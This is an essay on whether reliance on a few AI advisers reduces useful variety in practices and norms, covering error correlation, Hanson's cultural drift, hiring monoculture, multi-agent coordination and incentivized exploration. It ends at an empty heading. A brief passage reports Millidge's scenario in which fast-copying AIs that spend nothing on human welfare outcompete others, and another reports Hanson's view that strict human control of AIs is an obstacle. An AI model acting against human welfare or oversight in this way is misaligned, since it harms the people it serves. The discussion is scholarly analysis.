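Human experts often agree because they have similar training and use the same evidence. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) presents a mathematical model of this agreement, and the correlation between pieces of evidence is central to it. The paper cites average correlations of 0.60 between *Time* magazine staff who forecast its sales of pages, 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts, and 0.82 to 0.96 between economic forecasters.

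These figures are higher than most of the ones for AI models, but they measure correlation between the experts' judgements, not between their errors. Two forecasters who never made a mistake would have a correlation of 1, so the figures don't show that people are more likely than models to be wrong together.

Kohli offers a closer comparison, estimating that ten human judges counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the same sentence tasks. By the formula, this implies an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. The human figure is also close to the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. But the comparison favours people, because Kohli counted the majority's answer as correct, so a mistake that most people made could not count as an error.

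Medical diagnosis avoids this problem because the correct answer does not depend on a vote. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with physicians on 2,133 written cases. Each case's author had supplied a correct diagnosis, which experts had checked. The questions were open-ended, so there were many possible wrong answers. Even so, the models agreed with one another more than with the physicians, and the difference was especially large when both of the diagnosticians being compared were wrong.

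The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists of five possibilities in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Most of the models were more accurate than the average physician, but a single physician still named the correct diagnosis in 30 to 38 per cent of the cases a model had missed, and groups of five physicians did so in 55 to 65 per cent. A less accurate adviser can therefore be useful if she makes different mistakes.

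Combining the models also worked better here than in the studies by Kohli and by Manrique and colleagues. The five models' combined list included the correct diagnosis more often than any single model's list, but its first diagnosis was correct about as often as the best single model's. Zöller and colleagues gave more weight to models that had done well on other cases, which someone asking two chatbots at home could not easily do. A second model may therefore be more useful for suggesting possibilities to check than for deciding between them.

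The models in the medical study included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. Newer models probably miss fewer diagnoses, but it is unknown whether physicians would still catch as large a share of the misses.

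## Must whole societies differ, or is variety within one society enough?

When two models share a mistake, people can discover it only by comparing themselves with others who act differently. For a technique such as a baby's sleeping position, those others can be neighbors. The economist Robin Hanson argues that for norms they must live in another society, because people within a society have to share its norms. He thinks norms improve only when whole societies differ and the better ones win out, and that this process was failing long before people could ask AI models for advice. He is probably right that some norms can improve only through separate groups. But those groups can be much smaller than societies, and they don't have to collapse for others to learn from them.

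### Hanson's argument

In an interview with Ivan, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson distinguishes practices by the scale at which they can vary. One person can take up a new tool or song while her neighbours keep the old one. Other practices can vary only between companies, cities or nations, because people punish deviation or the law forbids it. Hanson's example is organ donation, which he says only Iran allows. (He presumably means paid donation, since unpaid donation is legal in most countries.) Someone who thinks paying donors would save lives can't simply try it. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* (2024), Hanson includes norms and status markers, the signs that show people whom to admire and copy, among the features that are hard to vary within a group.

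If a feature can't vary within a group, it can improve only through selection among groups. Hanson compares this with biology and business. He says more of today's life descends from fragmented habitats such as coral reefs and rainforests, which hold many small species, than from large uniform ones. He also says industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones. When asked how large the biological difference was, he called it substantial but did not have a figure.

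He then argues that the conditions for selection among societies have worsened in four ways.

| Condition | Around 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities, each of about 1,000 people | 100 to 200 national cultures, and largely a single culture among elites |
| Selection | Famine, disease and war destroyed communities with bad customs | Few cultures die, and differences in birth rates act slowly |
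| Time in which the world economy doubles | About 1,000 years | Less than 20 years |
| Attitude to change | People tried to keep the old ways | Activists and youth movements try to change norms |

Hanson uses "drift" to mean cultural change that we have no particular reason to expect to be useful. He concludes that shared norms are drifting away from what works, and he sees falling birth rates as the clearest sign. He expects the population to shrink, innovation to stall, and insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to eventually take over. His argument does not involve AI advice.

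### Why one person cannot improve some norms

A simple example supports Hanson's starting point. Suppose traders in a town can go to market on Monday or Saturday, and each has one trading partner. If both partners go on Monday, each gains 1. If both go on Saturday, each gains 2. If they go on different days, they gain nothing. When a share q of traders go on Saturday, a Saturday trader gains 2q on average and a Monday trader gains 1 − q. A trader therefore gains more by going on Saturday only if more than a third of the traders already go then.

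The table shows what happens if traders copy one another in proportion to what they gain.

| Share going on Saturday | Share in the next round |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 40% | 47% |
| 90% | 99% |

In the earlier copying example, a practice twice as good as its rival spread from one person in a hundred to a majority in seven rounds. Saturday is also twice as good as its rival, but when it starts with one person in a hundred, it almost disappears in one round. A few dissenters can therefore be enough for a better technique to spread, but not for a better norm of this kind.

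The town could still move its market to Saturday in other ways. It could copy a neighbouring town that prospers with a Saturday market, or it could fail and be replaced by people from that town. The traders could also meet and agree to switch. Hanson puts most weight on failure, so his conclusion depends on how well copying and agreement can bring about the same kind of change.

The answer also depends on how large the groups have to be. A market day, for example, only has to suit one town. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour* reports that people's willingness to help others varied greatly between suburbs of one city. The paper suggests that each suburb may have its own norms, but cautions that suburbs are administrative divisions and that the differences may instead reflect how hard life is there. Ivan objected that a company's finance department may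 learn more from other finance departments than from its own engineers. Hanson accepted that the scale differs between behaviours, and said he worries about those that can vary only on a very large scale. This narrower argument is easier to defend but covers fewer norms.

### How much variety has the world lost?

The world had roughly 600 million people in 1700, so hundreds of thousands of peasant communities is a reasonable estimate. But neighbouring villages shared religions, languages and marriage customs, so they were not independent experiments. The formula for the effective number of advisers gives a rough idea of how much this matters, although it was designed for averaging opinions, not for picking out the best. If the mistakes of 300,000 villages had an average correlation of only 0.01, the villages would count as about 100 independent ones. Two hundred nations would count as about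 67 with the same correlation, and as about two if the correlation were 0.5.

The loss thus depends much more on how alike nations have become than on how few they are, and Hanson has no measurement of how alike they are. He told Ivan that the hard part is deciding how much weight to give each kind of difference. He thinks food, clothing and favourite films hardly count, because people who differ in these ways still marry, work and raise children in much the same way. Ivan pointed out that religious and conservative people tend to have more children. Hanson replied that even ten such varieties would be far fewer than there used to be.

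Hanson's claim that change has become faster is easier to accept than his claim that it has become worse. Some changes in norms are sensible responses to new conditions, as when people have fewer children because more survive. On The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), Hanson allowed that people may have evolved useful ways of adjusting to wealth or crowding. He said we can't be confident about any single change, but guessed that a thousand of them together are probably harmful.

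### Selection without collapse

Hanson has in mind a process that researchers call cultural group selection. They developed the theory mainly to explain why people cooperate with strangers. One objection is that migration between groups should wear away the differences that selection needs. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* gives the usual reply that migrants may adopt the customs of the group they join, so cultural differences can survive even as genetic ones fade. The paper also calls the theory controversial and says the evidence for it is mainly indirect, such as historical cases that fit it.

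Smith (2020) reviews the debate in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* and finds that cultural groups certainly compete, but doubts that people adopt their groups' norms as unquestioningly as the theory tends to assume. People seem to judge norms and reshape them for their own benefit where they can. This often benefits the group too, because individuals tend to do well when their group does. If Smith is right, selection among groups mattered less in the past than Hanson supposes, and its weakening has done less harm.

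A simulation by Markov and Markov, in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, gives Hanson some support. Competition between groups removed harmful cultural traits, which selection among individuals could hardly do. But it also made culture less diverse, reducing the variety that selection depended on.

Groups can compete without destroying one another. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* distinguishes three ways in which one group's culture can replace another's: the group grows faster, its neighbours copy it, or it wins a direct conflict. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* explains when copying is likely to work. Lobster fishers in Maine belong to local groups known as gangs. A gang can copy its neighbours' use of radios because the antennas are visible on their boats. Good bookkeeping is hidden from other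 gangs, so it may spread only as gangs without it die out.

Most norms probably fall somewhere between antennas and bookkeeping. A government can read another country's laws and statistics far more easily than a villager in 1700 could learn about customs a hundred miles away, so selection by copying may have grown stronger while selection by collapse weakened. Hanson himself believes that liberal norms spread because other countries saw the most liberal societies succeed. But it is hard to tell which of a successful country's many norms made it succeed, and countries that copy one another become more alike. (In the simulations by Zhong and colleagues, separate groups protected the less harmful way of using AI only when people mostly copied members of their own group.)

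### Correcting norms on purpose

The traders can agree to switch to Saturday without a rival town or a disaster if they can work out in advance that Saturday is better. Science and politics sometimes make this possible. Parents stopped putting babies to sleep on their fronts because researchers counted deaths. This didn't require any society to collapse, though the researchers did need babies who slept in different positions. But sleeping position is a technique with a measurable result. A norm about marriage or authority is harder to judge because it affects many things at once, often decades later, and people disagree about which results matter.

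Hanson thinks the record of companies should make us pessimistic about fixing a nation's culture. A company's managers can dismiss almost anyone and may earn a fortune if they repair a failing culture, but they seldom manage it. On the Jim Rutt Show, Rutt, who has led two such rescues, guessed about a third succeed, and Hanson suspected that even some of those were not real successes. A nation's leaders have less power over its culture and less to gain from improving it.

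The anthropologist Robert Boyd is more optimistic, at least about technology. In an interview quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he says that science and engineering now have institutions of their own, so their progress depends less on population size than informal innovation in villages does. This is a stronger reply to Hanson's fear that a smaller population would stop innovating than to his argument about norms, since Hanson agrees that technology is still improving quickly.

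Deliberate reform has changed norms too. In 1833, after decades of campaigning, the British Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire. Hanson could reply that a successful campaign doesn't prove that the new norm helps a society last. But slave societies had lasted for thousands of years, so a society's survival was a poor guide to whether slavery was right.

Hanson doesn't think societies must always fail for norms to improve. In an October 2026 post on *Overcoming Bias*, he looks for ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation".

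### Is what survives any good?

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks for whom cultural drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection is working as it should. Humanity survives, and only people who value liberal culture have lost something. Hanson replied in the comments that this loss is his concern. People value parts of their culture that would disappear with it, just as Romans who loved their culture had reason to prevent its fall. He added that the collapse of a culture that is now global would probably do widespread damage.

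Hanson's reply makes the argument coherent, but it also means that more selection is not always better. He most wants to save open inquiry, which he doesn't expect the Amish to value. A norm that helps a group multiply can be cruel to its members. We therefore need a separate reason to want any particular norm to win.

The takeover is also far from certain. Hanson says that there are 400,000 Amish and that their number doubles every 20 years, so they would dominate in another couple of centuries. At that rate there would be about 410 million of them after 200 years and 13 billion after 300. The forecast assumes that the Amish keep having large families, that their children keep joining, and that nothing else changes the world's population.

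### Do people in different countries get the same advice?

If Hanson is right, reliance on a few AI models matters least for techniques and most for norms. People who follow advice about a technique can be compared with others in the same society who don't, but judging a norm may require comparison with another country. Some cultural variation disappeared before AI, when nations absorbed their villages and elites began to resemble one another. AI could reduce it further by giving people everywhere the same advice about family, marriage and authority.

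*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users in ten countries. The dilemmas included a family pressing a woman to accept an arranged marriage and a choice between a job abroad and ageing parents. Two other AI models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

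The advice varied by country. For Americans, who asked in English and did not name their country, its average score was 4.23. For users who wrote in English and said they came from one of the other nine countries, the average was 3.71, ranging from 3.05 for India to 4.40 for Germany. When users also wrote in the local language, the average changed little, though Claude's advice became slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist. However, the scoring models had access to each user's country, so they may have scored similar advice differently.

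Jeripity Venkata also compared the advice with surveys of what people in each country believe, and concluded that it was too individualist by an average of 0.76 points on a scale of 1 to 5. Nigeria had the largest gap, while advice for Japan seemed too collectivist. The size of these gaps is doubtful because of how the study converted survey answers to that scale. Nigeria got the lowest possible score on both marriage dilemmas, so no advice on them could have seemed too collectivist for Nigeria. Japan got the highest possible score on four of the ten dilemmas, so no advice on those could have seemed too individualist.

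Using a model from another country may not bring in many different values. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All the models answered more like Americans. On questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, changed the results only slightly. But a model might respond differently to someone seeking advice about a real problem than it does to a survey.

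Some variety comes from language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that the same model's moral judgements differ between languages, but only partly match the values of each language's speakers. This mismatch matters less for selection, since an unfamiliar norm can also be worth comparing, than for a user who follows the advice and has to live with relatives who may not share its values.

None of these studies measured whether countries' norms are becoming more alike. A single user can seldom change a norm by following a chatbot's advice, for the same reason that one trader can't change a town's market day. But if a model persuaded half of the traders to go on Saturday instead, nearly all the others would join them within a few rounds. Shared advice can thus help people escape a bad norm that none of them could abandon on their own. It could also lead them into one, and if it did so in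 many countries at once, there might be no country left with a better norm for comparison.

### Could competition among AIs restore selection?

Hanson hopes AI might repair some of the damage from cultural drift. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he suggests that people who don't want markets to govern more of human life may accept markets governing much of AIs' lives. Competition among AIs could then be strong enough to keep their culture adaptive.

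Hanson names two attitudes that could prevent separate AI cultures from developing and competing. If people love AIs too much, they may grant AIs rights that shield them from competition, as laws now shield workers. If people fear AIs too much, they may pass laws requiring AIs to follow human culture. Hanson wants people to see AIs as neither sacred nor satanic.

*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* applies Hanson's conditions for selection to AIs and to simulated human brains. Selection would probably become much stronger, because owners could copy digital minds so quickly that wages would fall to the cost of running them. Variety could fall, because cheap communication would push digital minds towards a single culture, or rise, because different groups might handle the transition to AI differently. Hanson sees no reason for their norms to drift less than ours, relative to the pace of their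 world, and he sees a drawback in strict human control, which could keep them from forming cultures of their own.

His post *AI is Acceleration* argues that competition has kept work and technology adaptive while friendship, parenting and government have drifted. It also argues that AIs working for subsistence wages could bring those three areas back under selection sooner. He is less hopeful in *Our Eight Great Contests*, which says that even AIs able to replace humans in most jobs would probably suffer from cultural drift.

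Even if competition improved AI culture, human norms might not benefit, because the winners would be the AIs that earned the most or spread the fastest. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge draws on an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander to consider the danger that AIs which copy themselves quickly could end up in extremely harsh competition. There, an AI that spent resources on human welfare could lose to one that didn't. The controls that Hanson counts as an obstacle to selection may prevent this.

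Competition between today's chatbots is milder but has a related weakness. Companies gain customers when users like the advice, and users usually judge advice long before they can see its effects on, say, a marriage or a child.

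## When is one accurate adviser better than many different ones?

Variety harms the people who end up following the worse practices. One accurate adviser does better than many different ones when nobody can learn from comparing results, when a bad result is obvious without any comparison, or when people have to coordinate with one another. Many advisers do better when a comparison reveals something nobody could see alone, provided it comes soon enough.

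### What uniform advice offers

People with the worst practices often have the least access to experts. A family that is friends with a doctor can ask her about a baby's fever, while another may have only a neighbour's guess. A chatbot that gives both families the same good answer helps the second one more.

Something similar seems to happen at work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) cites evidence that an AI assistant for technical support made less skilled staff more productive by passing on the habits of more capable staff. But in the paper's own experiment, in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, the AI improved the conversations without solving more of the customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of the best performers.

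Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, gave its clinicians a single AI adviser. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians who had it made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. A later randomised trial covered 9,691 patients, and the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported it, says that the AI again improved clinical decisions. But patients were no healthier in the short term. According to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0 per cent of the others. Failures were rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement.

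A single adviser is also easier to correct. When someone finds a mistake, a company can change its chatbot's answer for everyone, whereas it can't change the copies of a childcare book that people already own. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) add in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that discrimination may be easier to detect when every employer uses the same algorithm, because the results follow directly from one ranking.

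### Ten towns

Suppose ten towns each choose between a good practice, which produces one good result a year, and a bad one, which produces none. If all ten follow the same adviser, who is right with probability 0.8, they average 8 good results a year, though the actual number is either 10 or 0. If each town decides separately and is right with probability 0.6, the average is 6.

If the separate towns compare results after one year and copy whichever practice did better, they will almost always have a good one to copy, because the chance that all ten chose badly is 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000. From the second year, the towns therefore get almost 10 good results a year on average.

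| Total good results after | One adviser | Separate towns that compare after a year | Separate towns that never compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 years | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| 3 years | 24 | 26 | 18 |
| 10 years | 80 | 96 | 60 |

The separate towns draw level after two years and lead from the third. If they can't compare results, they never catch up.

Let a be the adviser's accuracy, s the accuracy of a town deciding for itself, and L the number of years before the towns can compare. The separate towns fall behind by 10(a − s) good results a year while they wait, then gain 10(1 − a) a year. They draw level after

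L × (1 − s)/(1 − a) years.

| Adviser's accuracy | Each town's accuracy | Years before results can be compared | Years until the separate towns draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 20 | 160 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

If the adviser is very accurate and a harm takes 20 years to appear, variety produces a gain only after 160 years. By then, conditions will probably have changed, and the people who bore the losses will have died.

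The formula assumes that at least one town gets it right. If each town had less than about a 15 per cent chance of being right, all ten would fail more than a fifth of the time, and they would never overtake the adviser. Shared mistakes can also prevent them from overtaking the adviser, even when each town is much more accurate. Suppose that in one case out of five all ten towns make the same mistake, and that otherwise each is right 75 per cent of the time. Each town's overall accuracy is still 60 per cent, but copying now raises the average to only 8 good results a year, which the single adviser achieved from the start.

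Variety helps when a town can't tell from its own results that something is wrong but can tell by looking at another town. If a bad result is plain to anyone, as with a recipe that makes people ill, the towns that followed the adviser can also switch after a year. They then have 8 good results in the first year and 10 in every later one, and the separate towns never make up their slow start. Comparisons between towns can also mislead, as they would have misled parents who judged sleeping positions by how well their babies slept.

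### When a better ranking leads to worse hires

A shared adviser can do harm even when nobody learns from anyone else's results. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each want to hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest applicant on its list still available.

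As an example of what can go wrong, suppose there are three applicants and the firms care only about getting the best one. In the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of applicants in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. Let the factor be 2 for a firm's own ranking and 2.2 for the algorithm's.

| Chance of hiring the best applicant | Separate rankings | Shared algorithm |
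|---|---|---|
| Firm that hires first | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| Firm that hires second | 31.3% | 27.4% |
| Either firm | 88.4% | 87.6% |

The algorithm helps the first firm. But when the first firm passes over the best applicant, the second firm does better with a separate assessment than with the same list, which failed to put that applicant first. In this case, the second firm loses slightly more than the first gains.

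Both firms will use the algorithm anyway. A firm doesn't know whether it will hire first or second, so its chance of getting the best applicant is an average over the two positions. If its rival ranks applicants for itself, switching to the algorithm raises that chance from 44.2 to 46.3 per cent. If its rival already uses the algorithm, switching raises it from 43.1 to 43.8 per cent. So each firm switches whatever the other does, and both end up at 43.8 per cent, though they would have had 44.2 per cent if both had ranked for themselves.

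Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under the Mallows model, however accurate two firms' own rankings are, some more accurate algorithm would leave the firms worse off if both used it. A sufficiently accurate algorithm leaves both better off, and the losses in their examples are small. In one example the firms' hires were worth about 4 per cent less, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551.

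*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) studies a more general version with any number of firms and sources of advice. It shows that when each firm chooses the advice that suits it best, the people hired are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible choice of advice. This guarantee is weak, but it rules out losing most of the value. The result assumes that no applicant is worse than an empty post and that each source is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than the wrong one.

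The argument applies poorly to household practices because an applicant hired by one employer is unavailable to others, whereas two families can both adopt the best way of feeding a baby. With the accuracies above, a family would choose the best of three practices 60 per cent of the time by following the shared ranking and 57 per cent of the time by using its own, so the shared ranking is better at first. However, the chance that at least one of the two families finds the best practice is 82 per cent with separate rankings and 60 per cent with the shared one. The families benefit from this difference only if they later compare results, as in the ten towns.

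### What changes in a large market

That model has only two firms, which hire one person each, and applicants have no say in where they work. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) models many firms competing for many applicants, who prefer some firms to others. A firm makes offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and each applicant accepts the offer they like best.

For the firms, the case for separate rankings becomes much stronger as the number of firms grows. An applicant who needs only one offer gets a job if her highest score is above the cutoff. With many firms, almost everybody gets a lucky score somewhere, so the luck roughly cancels out and the better applicant nearly always has the higher best score. The market therefore comes close to hiring only the best people, even though each firm judges poorly. Adding firms makes no difference under a shared ranking,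 because each applicant still has only one score.

For applicants, the conclusion is the opposite. Anyone who scores above the cutoff in a shared ranking gets an offer from every firm and can take her first choice. With separate rankings, she may have to settle for a firm that happened to overrate her. Peng and Garg also argue that a single algorithm leaves no more people out of work than separate ones would, because the number of jobs is fixed. It does change who goes without a job, since one bad score can exclude a strong applicant everywhere.

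Separate rankings also reward people who send many applications, since each application is another chance of a lucky score. A shared ranking removes that advantage. In American college admissions, students who applied to 15 or more colleges were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

The system can still be unfair in some respects. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2025), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, find that when colleges agree more closely about one group of students than another, students in the first group are more likely to get no place, because they have fewer independent second chances. This can happen even if each college, taken alone, treats the groups equally.

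Peng and Garg tested their predictions with simple statistical models that predicted people's incomes from census data. In 47 of 50 trials with Texas data, five firms chose better applicants when each used a different model than when they all shared one, whichever model they shared. With California data, this happened in only 19 trials, although separate models beat the average shared model in 44. In all 50 Texas trials, applicants got firms they liked better when the firms shared a model.

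The firms' advantage from variety depends on the kind of errors they make. In a follow-up, *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (2024), Peng and Garg show that if wild overestimates are common enough, firms that rank applicants separately in a very large market end up choosing at random. For example, if each of 100 firms independently has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a hopeless applicant for a star, about 63 per cent of hopeless applicants will impress at least one firm.

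### Pooling opinions

A single adviser could combine what many separate advisers know. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, a shared ranking that averaged every firm's separate estimate produced the best hires, because each decision drew on all the estimates. Separate rankings did nearly as well, while an ordinary shared ranking did noticeably worse.

The ten towns could also pool their opinions by voting before they choose. If they settled ties by tossing a coin, the vote would be right about 73 per cent of the time, so they would average 7.3 good results in the first year instead of 6. But they would all make the same choice, so whenever the vote was wrong, no town would have a better result for the others to learn from.

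Hedden and Raghavan regard this failure to explore as perhaps the most compelling objection to a single adviser. (Raghavan also wrote the 2021 paper on the two firms, so he has argued on both sides.) They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options, each picking the one with the better record so far. As with Zollman's medical researchers, an unlucky start can lead everyone to abandon the better option permanently. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough time, society is more likely to be wrong about which option is better if everyone shares one record than if separate groups keep their own.

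They think real systems are less vulnerable, since large websites deliberately try out uncertain options, tastes differ, and not everyone follows the algorithm's suggestions. In hiring, firms also can't all take the same applicant, so they have to try others. Household advice lacks that last protection, because a billion people can all follow the same tip. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that pooling also has a practical difficulty, since somebody must still form the separate opinions.

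### When people have to fit in with one another

Some practices, like the traders' market day, work only if people agree on them. If ten neighbouring towns each tossed a coin to decide which side of the road to drive on, all ten would agree about once in 512 attempts. An adviser would solve the problem at once by naming either side, and the towns would gain nothing by trying the other, since both work equally well.

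People who share resources need a different kind of coordination, which often means doing different things. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared two ways of using AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Either one agent (a coordinator) served all the users, or each user had a separate agent in a team whose members could message one another. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, urgent patients needed appointments at a clinic that was already full, so each booking meant moving someone else's appointment.

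| Results with Claude Opus 5 | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release: share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, where groups ordered food or booked trips together, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

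The separate agents failed in several ways. In the computing task, no agent took charge of deciding which jobs mattered most. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but often had not read it before ordering.

These results favour a single decision-maker rather than a single model. Every team ran on the same model as the coordinator that outperformed it, so the coordinator's advantage came from having access to all the requests. People who each ask the same chatbot in private are like the team, because each conversation includes only one person's request.

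Giving everyone the same correct information can make a group perform worse. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 agents each had a job to send to one of two servers. One server could handle six jobs a round and the other two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received and completed, all 16 chose the larger one, and the ten whose jobs failed then all switched to the smaller one. After two rounds they had finished eight jobs, though a sensible split would have finished all 16. The agents finished their jobs sooner when these figures were hidden.

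People may be better at avoiding such crowds. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which human players learned to make different choices from one another when the game rewarded it, while language models kept making similar ones. But the remedy can be simple. Ezaki and colleagues got two of the models they tested to spread requests across the servers by giving each agent a different number, without telling it what the number was for.

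Coordination doesn't always need a coordinator, either. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent at the clinic to book urgent patients the same day, to act on news from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 71 to 95 per cent, well above the coordinator's 84. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the coordinator had not received those instructions. But the result does show that separate agents can share a resource well if they follow common rules about it, and such rules leave the agents' users free to differ about everything else.

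## Can variety be kept or restored on purpose?

An AI adviser with millions of users could deliberately recommend different practices to different people, find out how they fared and pass on what worked. It could do this far faster than villages that learned by watching one another for generations. This is the best reply to the worry about uniform advice, and economists have worked out how such an adviser might operate. But no AI company is publicly known to do it for health or personal advice. Chatbots can be made to give varied answers in easier ways, though there is little evidence that these change what people do.

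### Why people leave the testing to others

Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, imagine people who arrive one at a time and choose once between two options, each wanting the best result for herself. Someone who tests a doubtful option can expect a worse result, and the test mainly benefits those who come later, so nobody volunteers.

In their example, option A pays a fixed amount that nobody knows in advance, between −1 and 5 with an average of 2. Option B pays between −5 and 5, with an average of 0. Each option pays everyone the same amount, so a single try reveals that amount.

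The first person takes A. If everyone can see the result, the second person tries B only if A yielded less than 0, which has a one-in-six chance. Otherwise everyone takes A forever, even if B would have yielded 5.

Now suppose only an adviser sees the results, and it recommends B to the second person whenever A's payoff was less than 1. She knows this rule but not A's payoff. If the adviser recommends B, she can infer that A's payoff was between −1 and 1, which averages 0, the same as B. She has no reason to refuse, and the chance that somebody tests B doubles to one in three.

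The third person may hear "take B" for two reasons. In about 17 cases in 100, the second person has tried B and found it better, and the third gains 2.53 on average by following the advice. In about 24 cases in 100, nobody has tried B, and the third person becomes the tester, losing 1.73 on average. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the gain and the loss nearly cancel out, so the advice is still just worth following. As more information reaches the adviser, it can recommend tests with larger average losses.

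| Person | Tests B if A paid | Chance that someone has tested B by then |
|---|---|---|
| Second | Up to 1.00 | 33% |
| Third | 1.00 to 2.46 | 58% |
| Fourth | 2.46 to 3.57 | 76% |
| Fifth | 3.57 to 4.45 | 91% |
| Sixth | 4.45 to 5.00 | 100% |

(Kremer and colleagues put the third person's limit at 3.23 and have the fourth finish the test, but their calculation includes cases in which the second person found B worse. The table leaves those out.)

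From then on, everyone gets the better option. Later users average 2.60, compared with 2.25 if all results had been public. The adviser's task is even easier if people don't know their place in the queue, as chatbot users wouldn't. Each of them then has reason to follow a policy that is best for the average user.

Real results depend partly on luck, so one tester is not enough. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) describes a simple solution, which is to hide a few tests among many ordinary recommendations. By the chapter's general formula, the adviser in this example could safely pick about one user in 360 at random to test B. Even if a chatbot had recommended front sleeping to all but one family in 360, a study of about 1.4 million babies would have been large enough to detect the danger, on the figures used earlier. A very popular chatbot could plausibly advise that many parents.

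This kind of testing provides a comparison group, but someone still has to think of the alternative being tested. Once the adviser has found the better option, it recommends that option to everyone, so it would have to start testing again whenever conditions changed.

### Secrets, second opinions and rivals

The scheme works because the adviser does not disclose results. Kremer and colleagues mention an Israeli court that ordered the government to reveal the outcomes of child liver transplants in public hospitals. The evidence was far from statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly chose to go abroad, and the operations in Israel virtually stopped, which ended the chance to learn more from them. Yet few people would want to deny those parents the figures.

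Users could agree in advance to some recommendations being tests without knowing which ones, much as patients do in a blinded trial. In the model, users even know the policy. But Slivkins points out that people may dislike being singled out for testing, or refuse advice that comes without evidence. A chatbot's users can also ask why it recommended something, and a full answer would reveal the test.

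Paying testers would remove the need for secrecy. In the example, a single payment of at most 5 would persuade the second person to try B even if all the results were public, and every later user would gain 0.35 on average. With noisy results, the adviser would have to pay thousands of people. A large company could still easily afford that, but it might be wrong to pay parents to take risks with their children.

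People can also ask a friend or a second chatbot, which may protect a parent from a mistake but makes deliberate testing harder. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example in which each user has an even chance of privately seeing all earlier results, and the adviser can't tell who has. Informed users refuse to test the second option when the first has done well, so no recommendation to test it can be worth following for everybody. The adviser can still learn by sending well-chosen information instead of recommendations, but Chakarov and colleagues show that in some other cases no method works.

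Competition may discourage testing too. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) models two companies that learn only from their own users. If every user picks the company that currently promises the better result, each company's best strategy is never to experiment, because experiments make its service worse today and drive away the people it would have learned from. If some users choose at random, a company that experiments well can eventually win over the rest. In simulations, a company that entered the market first also had more reason to experiment. The provider best placed to test its advice may therefore be one with a secure lead, so more competition between AI companies may not restore variety.

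### What it would take in practice

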